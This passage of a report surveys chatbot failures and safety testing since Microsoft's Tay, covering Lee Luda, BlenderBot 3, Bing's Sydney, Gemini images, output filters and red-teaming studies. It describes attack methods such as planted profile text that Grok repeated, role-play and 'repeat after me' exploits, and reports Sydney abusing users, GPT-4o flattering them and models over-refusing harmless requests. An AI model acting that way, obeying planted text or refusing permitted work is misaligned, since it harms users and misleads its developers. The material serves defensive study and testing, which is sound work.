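Microsoft never published a full investigation of Tay, so outsiders have to infer the incident's influence on later reforms from their timing and from remarks by the company's managers. In 2017 Microsoft set up Aether, an internal committee that advises its leaders on the risks of AI. In March 2018 Harry Shum, who then ran its AI and research division, said that the company would add an ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility audits that products go through before release. A year later Diana Kelley, a senior Microsoft security specialist, told ZDNet that learning from Tay had been an important part of expanding its AI team's knowledge.

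An audit before release addresses part of what went wrong, because it lets someone outside the product team ask what hostile users might do. It would help only if the reviewers knew about functions like "repeat after me" and could delay a launch. Shum's statement shows only that Microsoft had announced the remedy, and is not evidence that it worked. Microsoft released its next English-language chatbot, Zo, in December 2016, before either reform. Its Bing chatbot went badly wrong in public in 2023 despite both.

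### Lee Luda

A chatbot can also take on the public's prejudices before launch. In late December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. The Guardian reported in January 2021 that the chatbot had expressed disgust at lesbians and made hateful remarks about other minorities. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended Lee Luda that month.

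Luda's language came from private conversations. Scatter Lab also ran an app called Science of Love, whose users uploaded their KakaoTalk messages to find out what a partner felt about them. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission reported on 28 April 2021 that the company had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people, or nearly 16,000 per person, to train Luda's model. Scatter Lab had also built a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, from which Luda picked its replies.

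This design explains two faults. People write things to a partner that they would not say to a stranger, including slurs, and a program that selects real sentences can repeat those slurs word for word to someone else. It can also pass on names and addresses. The commission found that Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted such details in the messages it used for training.

The commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. Science of Love's users had accepted a privacy policy that mentioned developing new services, but the commission decided that they could not have expected this to include a chatbot. The other people in the uploaded conversations may not have agreed to anything. Tay's developers had at least described their material as anonymised public data. The Luda case showed that a chatbot's training data could be unlawfully sourced as well as offensive, and that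 developers need to check for both.

Scatter Lab tested a new version of Luda in early 2022 and launched it that October. The company stripped personal details from the training data and stopped taking the chatbot's replies from its users' private messages. It also added software to recognise abusive conversations, and penalties for users who persisted in them. The first two changes keep the chatbot from passing somebody's private sentences to a stranger, but a model trained on the same kind of conversation can still compose new insults. The uneventful relaunch does not show how much safer the second Luda was. Measuring that would require putting the same questions to both versions.

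### BlenderBot 3

Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to keep the benefits of learning from the public while guarding against people like Tay's abusers. It opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users had to acknowledge that it might make false or offensive statements and agree not to provoke them deliberately. The chatbot could search the internet, and its language model had 175 billion adjustable numbers.

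Users could give each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. If they disliked one, they could say whether it was off-topic, nonsensical, rude or bad in some other way. Meta saved this feedback to train later versions rather than updating the model during conversations, which gave its researchers time to remove material from users acting in bad faith.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Da Ju and colleagues at Meta studied how a chatbot can learn from the public when some users are trolls. A troll might mark a harmless reply as toxic and a toxic one as harmless. A developer can check each judgement separately and discard those that seem wrong, but honest users make mistakes too. The researchers had more success with methods that looked at everything a person had submitted. Someone whose judgements are repeatedly wrong is probably a troll, so the developer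 can distrust all of that person's contributions, including those that look plausible individually.

The Tay episode illustrates the method's limits. The method needs several judgements from each person, so a troll can evade it by opening a new account. If it identifies trolls by their disagreement with everyone else, a large group from a message board could agree among themselves and make honest users look unreliable.

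Three days after the launch, Meta reported on the first 70,000 conversations. A quarter of the participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the chatbot's messages. They had flagged 0.11 per cent of its replies as inappropriate, 1.36 per cent as nonsensical and 1 per cent as off-topic. If these are percentages of the 260,000 messages, participants flagged about 290 replies as inappropriate. By then, journalists had published examples in which BlenderBot repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories.

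These facts are consistent, because at the same rate Tay's 96,000 tweets would have included about 106 offensive ones, enough for a scandal. That figure also depends on users reporting offensive replies, and someone who has just coaxed a chatbot into a slur may not want to report it. The rate does not measure the defence against trolls either, because the replies came from the first public version, before Meta had trained a new one on the public's feedback. Meta had the safeguard in place at release, unlike Microsoft in 2016, but the published rate cannot show whether it worked.

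### From learning to reading

Most developers now handle public feedback roughly as Meta did. They collect conversations and ratings, filter them, and use some to train a later version, which they can test before release. Users can still push a model in a bad direction this way, as OpenAI found when thumbs-up clicks helped make GPT-4o flatter its users, but it takes longer than if the chatbot retrained on each conversation, and the developer has a chance to notice.

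Many chatbots now also take in what the public writes while they answer a question. The software around the model may fetch web pages, social media posts or the user's profile, and the model composes its reply from this text, the system prompt and the question. A stranger's post can therefore influence the answer without any training. In July 2025, for instance, Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* described the researcher Simon Willison's discovery that Grok looked up Elon Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions. The same month, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an outdated instruction that had made it copy the tone of posts on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

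The fetched text can also contain commands. A language model receives both instructions and information as a sequence of words, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the operator's instructions from a stranger's text on a web page. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection.

In August 2026, users of X played a trick on Grok that closely resembled the one played on Tay. They put inflammatory statements in their profiles and got Grok to repeat them as if they were its own opinions (IBTimes UK, 2026). In the resulting posts, Grok accused Musk, whose company had made it, of a serious crime for which there was no evidence, and called for his assassination.

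IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributed the explanation in its title to Grok. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a chatbot asked to explain its mistake composes a plausible answer without inspecting its own software. The press reports agree that the statements came from users' profiles, but they do not establish whether Grok obeyed an instruction hidden there or simply repeated the profile text as asked. The second would hardly be an injection, because it would amount to a "repeat after me" request with the words stored in a profile.

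Planted text is easier for the developer to deal with if the chatbot only reads it than if the chatbot learns from it. Removing the text normally ends its influence, unless the product has saved it in a memory of earlier conversations, and the developer does not have to restore an older model. But because the text has to be present to have an effect, the weakness is easy to miss in testing. The model may behave perfectly until it reads a profile that contains hostile text. A filter that checks only the user's question will miss the problem too, because the question may be a harmless request to describe somebody's account. Testers have to plant hostile text in posts, profiles and web pages, and check what the chatbot publishes after reading it.

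## Testing with hostile users before launch

Planting hostile text for a chatbot to read is one kind of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Microsoft seems to have tested Tay mainly on whether well-meaning people would enjoy it. Researchers later commonly cited Tay as a reason to test chatbots with hostile users.

Wolf and colleagues argued in 2017 that Microsoft should have expected an attack on Tay. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) built on that argument and cited evidence that hostility towards chatbots is common. In one earlier study, people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opened with Microsoft's admission of a "critical oversight" and used the phrase for any failure that human testers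 miss. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) listed Tay among the first and best-known cases of a chatbot producing harmful content.

The case for testing with hostile users holds whether Tay learned its slurs or only copied them. A tester told to make Tay post something vile would probably have found the "repeat after me" function quickly.

### Deciding whether to release a chatbot

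In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues named a type of failure after Tay and distinguished it from two others.

| Name | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator (Tay) effect | The chatbot produces harmful content itself | Tay wrote that it hated feminists |
| Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect | The chatbot agrees with harmful content or answers it badly | Told that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's Zo replied "Heck women" |
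| Impostor effect | The chatbot gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation | Asked how much a person on a strong painkiller could drink, Siri set an alarm |

ELIZA was an early chatbot that reflected users' own phrases back to them. The tweets that users dictated to Tay arguably belong with ELIZA's behaviour more than with the effect named after Tay. The distinction matters for testing because a program can search replies for slurs, but "I agree with you" is harmful only after a hateful message. Testers therefore have to score each reply together with the conversation before it.

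The paper also proposes eight topics for researchers to work through before they release a model. In the form of questions, they are:

1. What is the model for, and what else might people do with it?
2. Who will use it, including people the developer did not have in mind?
3. What benefits and harms could follow?
4. What do tests show about those benefits and harms?
5. What do outside experts and the people affected think?
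6. Which rules on access or use could limit the harm?
7. What will the developer tell users about the model and its limits?
8. How can users report problems, and how will their reports change the model?

Dinan and colleagues consider two cases. In one, researchers publish a model for others to download. They can attach a restrictive licence or approve each request, but they cannot easily tell how many people will use the model. In the other, researchers put the model on a website as a small demonstration. They can set a password, close access after a certain number of users and block anyone abusive.

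The second question would have made Microsoft think about who was on Twitter in 2016. But the list sets no minimum standard for launch, and Dinan and colleagues did not mean it to block useful research except in extreme circumstances. A team can answer every question honestly and still launch a bad chatbot. One suggestion also repeats a weakness of the Tay tests. For the website, the paper recommends a trial with a small group that roughly matches the intended audience, and such a group would not include trolls.

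### Paying people to attack

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) asked people to write offensive messages that an automatic detector would miss, then retrained the detector on its mistakes. Later, Xu and colleagues at Facebook paid workers to hold 14-turn conversations with a chatbot, try to goad it into unsafe replies and mark each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The workers produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those.

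The researchers trained a new detector on these conversations. When it flagged a message from the user or the chatbot, the chatbot changed the subject. The researchers then tested different versions of the chatbot on 180 attack conversations that they had kept out of training.

| Version of the chatbot | Acceptable replies under attack |
|---|---|
| No detector | 55.0% |
| Detector from the 2019 project | 78.2% |
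| New detector, trained without the attack conversations | 87.2% |
| New detector, trained with them | 94.4% |

People found the best-protected version about as engaging as the original. About one in 18 of its replies was still unacceptable, and the rate would probably be higher against real attackers, who would adapt to the new defence. The workers had no chance to do so, because they had written the 180 conversations against a mix of chatbots.

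Xu and colleagues also studied what made attackers successful. Workers got more unsafe replies when the instructions told them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing. The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15 per cent with each message in a conversation. The researchers thought the workers were learning the particular chatbot's weaknesses, and they advised others to make test conversations long enough for this to happen.

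Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected far more attacks for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 people in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts on models of three sizes with different protections. At each turn, the attacker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, attackers rated their own attempts from 0 for failure to 4 for great success, and by these ratings about 35 per cent succeeded.

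That figure depends heavily on who rates the attempts. When three reviewers judged a sample of 1,000, their agreement with the attackers and each other was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm.

The team used the attackers' choices between replies to train a scoring model that predicted which reply people would find less harmful. One version of the chatbot drafted 16 replies and showed the attacker the two with the best scores. It was the hardest to attack, but often because it was evasive. The team trained another version with reinforcement learning to give replies that scored well, and larger models trained this way were harder to attack. Showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made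 no clear difference, although it had reduced toxic output in the team's earlier tests with fixed prompts. A defence that works on fixed prompts can therefore do little against people who adapt their attacks.

The nearly 39,000 attempts still missed some kinds of attack. About 50 people made 80 per cent of them, and some reused one template with different words because they earned more by working faster. Anthropic's staff, trying attacks informally, found a class of attack that was missing from the collection. When they asked the model to play a malevolent character, it produced offensive text.

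### Attacks written by a model

Human attackers are slow and cost money, so Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, had a language model write the attacks. Their method had three steps:

1. One language model writes test questions.
2. The chatbot under test answers them.
3. A classifier, trained on the conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected, decides whether each answer is offensive.

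The team first asked a language model for a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million different questions, very few of them offensive, and the chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 per cent. So the chatbot could be offensive even when unprovoked. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for getting offensive answers. The rate rose above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Most of the questions were therefore exploiting the same weakness. Developers need varied attacks to find different faults, and concentrated ones to see how bad a known fault can get.

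Perez and colleagues also had the model generate names of groups and questions about them, so that the test was not limited to groups they had thought of. The chatbot spoke offensively about some groups much more often than others, and white men were among those it treated worst. The researchers suspected that the cause was its written instructions, which seemed to favour minority groups.

The researchers traced some faults to their source, such as a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in the training data. They suggested deleting such passages, blocking certain phrases and training the model against its bad answers, but did not test whether these fixes worked. Their classifier could also miss offensive answers, and it could not recognise kinds of harm it had not been trained to detect.

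The chatbots tested in these experiments are now obsolete, and researchers have largely moved from one-off collections of attacks to shared test suites and attacks gathered from real use. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026) cites two examples. HarmBench is a standard framework for comparing automated attacks and models' ability to refuse them. WildTeaming starts from jailbreaks invented by users, which are requests that get round a model's safety training. As the paper's title suggests, researchers have yet to settle what counts as a successful attack, the question that divided Anthropic's reviewers in 2022.

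### Why a clean test can precede a bad launch

Rare faults can escape a large test by chance. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the probability that n random test conversations all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a developer who runs 5,000 tests has about a 61 per cent chance (0.9999^5,000) of never seeing it. If the public then holds a million conversations, the fault will appear about 100 times, and one screenshot is enough to cause a scandal. The developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Even if all 5,000 tests are clean, the fault rate could still be as high as 600 per million conversations, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

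Hostile users make this worse because they search for the fault. Suppose ordinary users never trigger it, but one conversation in 100 is hostile and one in 100 of those succeeds. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, so a million conversations will include 10,000 hostile ones and produce about 100 faults. If someone finds a wording that works half the time and the other attackers copy it from a message board, the same number of hostile conversations will produce about 5,000.

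Targeted testing helps because hostile conversations are rare. With the same numbers, a random sample of 5,000 conversations contains only about 50 hostile ones. If the developer instead runs 500 tests that all imitate hostile users, the chance of missing the fault is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. This takes a tenth as many conversations and is far more likely to find the fault, provided the testers attack in the ways the public will. That condition easily fails. Anthropic's paid attackers, for example, never tried the role-playing attack.

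Developers can also get more information from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. A question that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. They call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. If n questions have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each user asks one of them once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

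1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of the danger usually comes from a few questions with high probabilities, and a small test may contain none of the worst. The researchers therefore estimate how bad the worst question in a larger set would be. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Near the top of the range, the score of the worst question in n roughly follows a straight line:

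log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line to the number of questions expected after launch. In experiments on dangerous chemistry and biology, they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. In 86 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use the forecast to learn of a fault before it appears. The method assumes that the test questions resemble those the public will ask, and that attackers do not adapt. Both assumptions would have been false for Tay, so forecasting can supplement hostile testers but not replace them.

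### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft again released a chatbot to the public in February 2023, this time inside its search engine, Bing. It had tested the system in limited trials for years. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) cites a Microsoft spokesperson who said the company began testing a chat feature based on earlier models, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. Users seem to have encountered it in Indonesia too.

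On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison quotes another reply from the thread, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and said it did not want feedback. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those other people got three months later. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Matsakis (2023) reports that the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the product was.

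Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February as a "copilot for the web" and opened it to a limited group of testers, including journalists. Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked to it for more than two hours. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) describes a nastier conversation, in which the chatbot called the technology reporter Matt O'Brien short, ugly and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. These answers weren't racist, but Microsoft had again released a chatbot that became abusive in public within days.

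Microsoft gave its explanation about a week after the launch, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give answers outside its "designed tone". It attributed this to very long conversations, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes copying the user's tone. Microsoft added that most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

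Both causes are plausible. A language model continues the whole conversation, so an angry exchange makes another angry message more likely. A year earlier, Perez and colleagues had found that a different chatbot, when attacked, tended to give more offensive replies as a conversation went on, and that each offensive reply made another more likely. They advised developers to end offensive conversations as soon as possible.

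Microsoft applied a blunter version of that advice on 17 February, limiting each conversation to five turns (a turn is a question and a reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* says that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. After each session, Bing cleared the conversation so that the model would start afresh. It also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

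The cap prevented the long conversations in which the fault appeared, but it did not repair the model. It also stopped users from having long conversations for harmless reasons, and many complained. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported. By 8 March the limits were ten and 120, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023). The session limit was still below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble.

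### What Microsoft had learned from Tay

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that month that Tay had been a catalyst, and that afterwards the company had to solve such problems to avoid similar mistakes. The way Microsoft handled Bing shows which lessons it had put into practice.

| Lesson from Tay | What Microsoft did with Bing |
|---|---|
| Study possible harms before launch | Its president, Brad Smith, said researchers, policy experts and engineers had done so and built special measurements |
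| Limit the first audience | It began with selected testers, though in more than 169 countries |
| Test as hostile or unusual users would | It did not find, or did not fix, the hostility in long conversations |
| Take early warnings seriously | It overlooked complaints from the earlier trials |
| Act quickly when something goes wrong | It introduced the cap ten days after launch |

Microsoft defended the missing test by pointing to the limits of internal testing. In The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), a reprint of Roose's column, Scott says such conversations "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* makes the milder claim that long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that finding them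 was the purpose of the preview.

This defence is partly right, because real users do things that no tester thinks of, and a limited preview is a sensible way to find out what they are. But testers could have found this fault before launch. Roose needed only a keyboard and two hours. Long conversations were rare among users, so a random sample would contain few of them, but a tester could have held as many as Microsoft wanted. Published research had already shown that attackers do better later in a conversation.

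The early complaints weaken the defence further. Matsakis reports that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first denied that anyone had complained of such behaviour during Sydney's year of trials in several markets. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints. The Indian trial used earlier models, so the complaints did not prove that the new version would behave the same way, but they gave Microsoft a reason to check. A limited trial protects the public only if the company reads the complaints and can use them to prepare for the next launch.

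### Hateful output in 2025 and 2026

When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, users of X called it "Tay 2.0". 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* points out that Grok was inconsistent that day, praising Hitler when users baited it and then calling him a genocidal monster when they followed up. Testers who ask such a system a question only once may get the good answer and miss the bad one, so they need to ask it many times.

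In March 2026, during that year's war with Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, put eight prompts in English and Persian to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It collected 800 answers, an average of 25 for each prompt and chatbot. All four chatbots rejected antisemitic ideas less well in Persian than in English, according to a July 2026 Jerusalem Post report on the study, *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*.

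One prompt asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism. Nearly all the English answers said it does, while the Persian answers tended to be vague or soften the charge. Another prompt asked whether US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", using a derogatory Persian term. The Persian answers treated this as a question about international relations and rarely mentioned antisemitism. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones, so Persian readers had less to check the answers against.

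Most of these failures are examples of the yea-sayer effect. The chatbots left a hateful premise unchallenged but did not become abusive themselves, as Tay had, so a filter that looks for slurs in their answers would flag few of them.

The study used eight prompts about one prejudice, several of them tied to a war then in progress, so it cannot show how often ordinary Persian speakers meet such answers. The ADL also decided what a good answer was, and some of its prompts mix antisemitism with disputed questions about American and Israeli policy. A vague answer to one of those prompts might reflect political caution rather than tolerance of hatred, though the "Jewlike" example is hard to explain that way. The comparison between languages is more reliable than any single judgement, because the same chatbots answered the same prompts.

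The ADL's comparison does not show why the gap exists, but it is probably partly because developers have trained and tested more in English. Xu and colleagues worked with English conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues recruited only people in the United States. Such attackers would not think of a Persian slur, and a chatbot that has learned to reject an insult in English may not recognise its Persian equivalent. Translating the English tests would not close the gap, because some insults exist in only one language.

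An overall failure rate can hide a fault in Persian conversations, just as it hid the errors of face-analysis software. If one conversation in 100 is in Persian, a random test of 5,000 includes about 50 in Persian. To find the fault before launch, a developer would have to recruit hostile testers fluent in Persian and to report their results separately.

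## Blocking offensive output and the bias that remains

When a tester or a customer finds an offensive output, the developer can correct the model or block that output. Blocking is so much quicker that some companies never correct the model.

### Google Photos

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, "gorillas". Google apologised, removed the label and promised longer-term fixes. Two former employees said in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that Google had trained the app on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it before launch. Removing the label did not change the training data or the testing.

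Journalists have since checked the app at least twice. For Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters searched 40,000 images. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. In 2023 The New York Times ran a similar test with 44 images, and searches for baboons and orangutans failed too, so the block had apparently grown over its eight years. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of labelling anything as a monkey or ape "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

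Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended removing the label, at least for a while. Few people need to search for gorillas, and the insult is severe. With billions of users, even a very rare mistake will reach somebody. This is a good argument for blocking the label at first, but a weaker one for keeping the block for eight years, because outsiders cannot tell whether Google has repaired the underlying fault. Google said it had diversified its image collections, but it never let users judge the result. Reporters also tried a photograph of a gorilla in Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with an image. It displayed pictures of other gorillas but did not name the animal. The software could evidently recognise gorillas by then, but the test does not show how often it would still mistake a person for one.

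The block also didn't fix Google's other products. In 2020 the company apologised after its Vision service labelled a thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and "electronic device" in a light-skinned one. In AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, the researcher Deborah Raji gave two explanations: development teams were overwhelmingly white and male, so they were unlikely to notice such results, and companies were only starting to set up formal tests for them. Facebook also attached "primates" to a video of Black men in 2021, more than a year after the video was posted, according to Michigan Public (2021).

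A person familiar with the matter told The New York Times that Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google corrected the fault before customers had the product. If that account is accurate, testing before launch led Google to fix the fault itself, which blocking the label had not done.

The 2023 test is the latest good evidence on gorillas. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as "nearly a decade" old and still in force. Google Photos was still blocking other words in August 2026, when a user could not search a private photo library for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana", according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). Searching for "hemp" brought up the same pictures. Word lists often stop people with an ordinary purpose and miss anyone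 who uses a synonym.

### Zo

Microsoft built topic blocking into Zo, the chatbot that followed Tay and ran until 2019. Zo changed the subject or ended the conversation when users brought up politics or certain religious and ethnic groups.

Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who had chatted with Zo for more than a year, complained in Quartz in July 2018 that it blocked sensitive topics regardless of context. Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened when a user said they sometimes got bullied, but when the user said they got bullied for being Muslim, it answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Microsoft had presumably meant the block to protect minorities from abuse, but here it made the chatbot colder towards a Muslim user who was being bullied.

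The block also let offensive output through. In July 2017 BuzzFeed News asked Zo about healthcare, and the chatbot called the Qur'an "very violent". Microsoft said that such answers were rare and that it had taken steps to prevent them. The failure probably occurred because Zo's blocks reacted mostly to what users wrote, and a question about healthcare contains no forbidden word. Checking the chatbot's replies would have been more likely to catch the remark.

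### What an output filter costs

An output filter checks a chatbot's replies for offensive content before users see them. The simplest kind compares each reply with a list of forbidden words, and a more flexible kind uses a classifier to score how likely the reply is to be hateful. If the score is above a set threshold, the product shows a stock refusal instead or has the chatbot write another reply.

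If hateful replies are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more harmless replies than hateful ones. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are hateful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the hateful replies and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would block 950 hateful replies and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful replies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
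| Harmless replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

About 91 per cent of the blocked replies are harmless, yet 50 hateful ones still get out. A stricter threshold might catch 99 per cent of the hateful replies and wrongly block 4 per cent of the rest. That would stop 40 more hateful replies but block 29,970 more harmless ones, or about 750 for each extra hateful reply stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the product. A user whose joke is blocked can ask for another, but a refusal matters more when someone asks where to report a racist attack.

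The wrongly blocked replies are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose the filter blocks 1 per cent of harmless replies, only 2 per cent of harmless replies mention a minority, and half of the filter's mistakes fall on those. It then blocks 25 per cent of harmless replies about minorities and about 0.5 per cent of other harmless replies. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reported a similar disparity in early hate-speech classifiers, which were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets.

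A chatbot can make the same mistake without a separate filter, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. Over-refusal means refusing or distorting a harmless request to avoid giving a harmful answer. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 questions that a model should refuse. Developers need both sets because a chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on the second set.

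### Gemini's image generator

Google's Gemini failed in 2024 because Google had tried to correct a different bias. Image generators tend to exaggerate the most common patterns in their training data. In 2023, Bloomberg analysed thousands of images from the generator Stable Diffusion and found that women made up about 3 per cent of the judges it depicted, compared with 34 per cent of judges in the United States. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people so that it would not always show one kind.

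Gemini's image generation feature launched at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from 1943, along with Vikings, popes and American founding fathers of various races. As The Washington Times (2024) reported, Gemini also declined to show images of white people, though it fulfilled similar requests for other groups. On 22 February Google paused the generation of all images of people.

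Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge, explained the failure the next day in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* He wrote that Google's tuning had failed to account for prompts that should clearly not show a range of people, which led to the historically false images. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, so it treated some harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them.

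Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail, but a simple version shows how it could go wrong. A product can add words such as "Black" or "female" to any prompt that describes a person without giving a race or sex. Users concluded that OpenAI was doing this with its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The rule works well for "a doctor", but it would also add those words to "a German soldier in 1943", even though the date and the uniform largely determine the soldier's race.

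The second part of Google's explanation, general caution, is less satisfying because it would make a model refuse requests for white and Black couples alike. If the model refuses mainly one of them, its training or filters must have treated the two words differently, and Google did not say how that happened.

Google could easily have found both faults by running a few hundred historical prompts and by submitting the same request with only the race changed. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in March that the company had "definitely messed up", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly. Google brought back images of people in late August 2024 with a newer model, first for paying customers. Even with better testing, Google would still have to choose whom to show for a prompt such as "a judge", and it had never explained that choice to users. A generator could match the real proportions in a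 particular country, show every group equally often or ask the user.

### The US order against "woke AI"

Gemini's pictures became an issue in American politics. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example, which doesn't name Google, is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings. Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and put historical accuracy first, and they must be ideologically neutral. Their developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

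The White House budget office turned this into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. Agencies had to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and update their procurement policies by March 2026. They must ask sellers for basic documents, such as a system card and an acceptable use policy, and provide a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. Under the order, a seller whose contract ends because it broke the principles may have to pay for removing its system.

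Supporters argue that a government should not pay for tools that give officials false answers, and that Gemini had shown this danger was real. They add that the order leaves private products alone and lets companies comply largely through disclosure. Critics object that the order is not neutral, since it calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the leading AI companies that the policy gave them a financial reason to avoid answers that would upset the administration. A company might also drop legitimate work on discrimination because it cannot tell what the order allows.

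The Gemini case supports the truthfulness principle much better than the neutrality one. Anyone can check the uniform and likely race of a German soldier in 1943, but people disagree about what a neutral answer on affirmative action would be, and the order includes no way to measure it. The order's enforcement has also given critics some grounds for criticism. In August 2025 Public Citizen and other campaign groups used the order's principles to argue that the government should not buy Grok, which had praised Hitler the month before. In September the government's purchasing agency signed an agreement to supply Grok to federal offices.

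### Judgements about dialect

A chatbot can be polite about a group and still treat its members worse than other people. This bias is harder to see than slurs or false pictures, and neither a filter nor someone reading one answer at a time would detect it.

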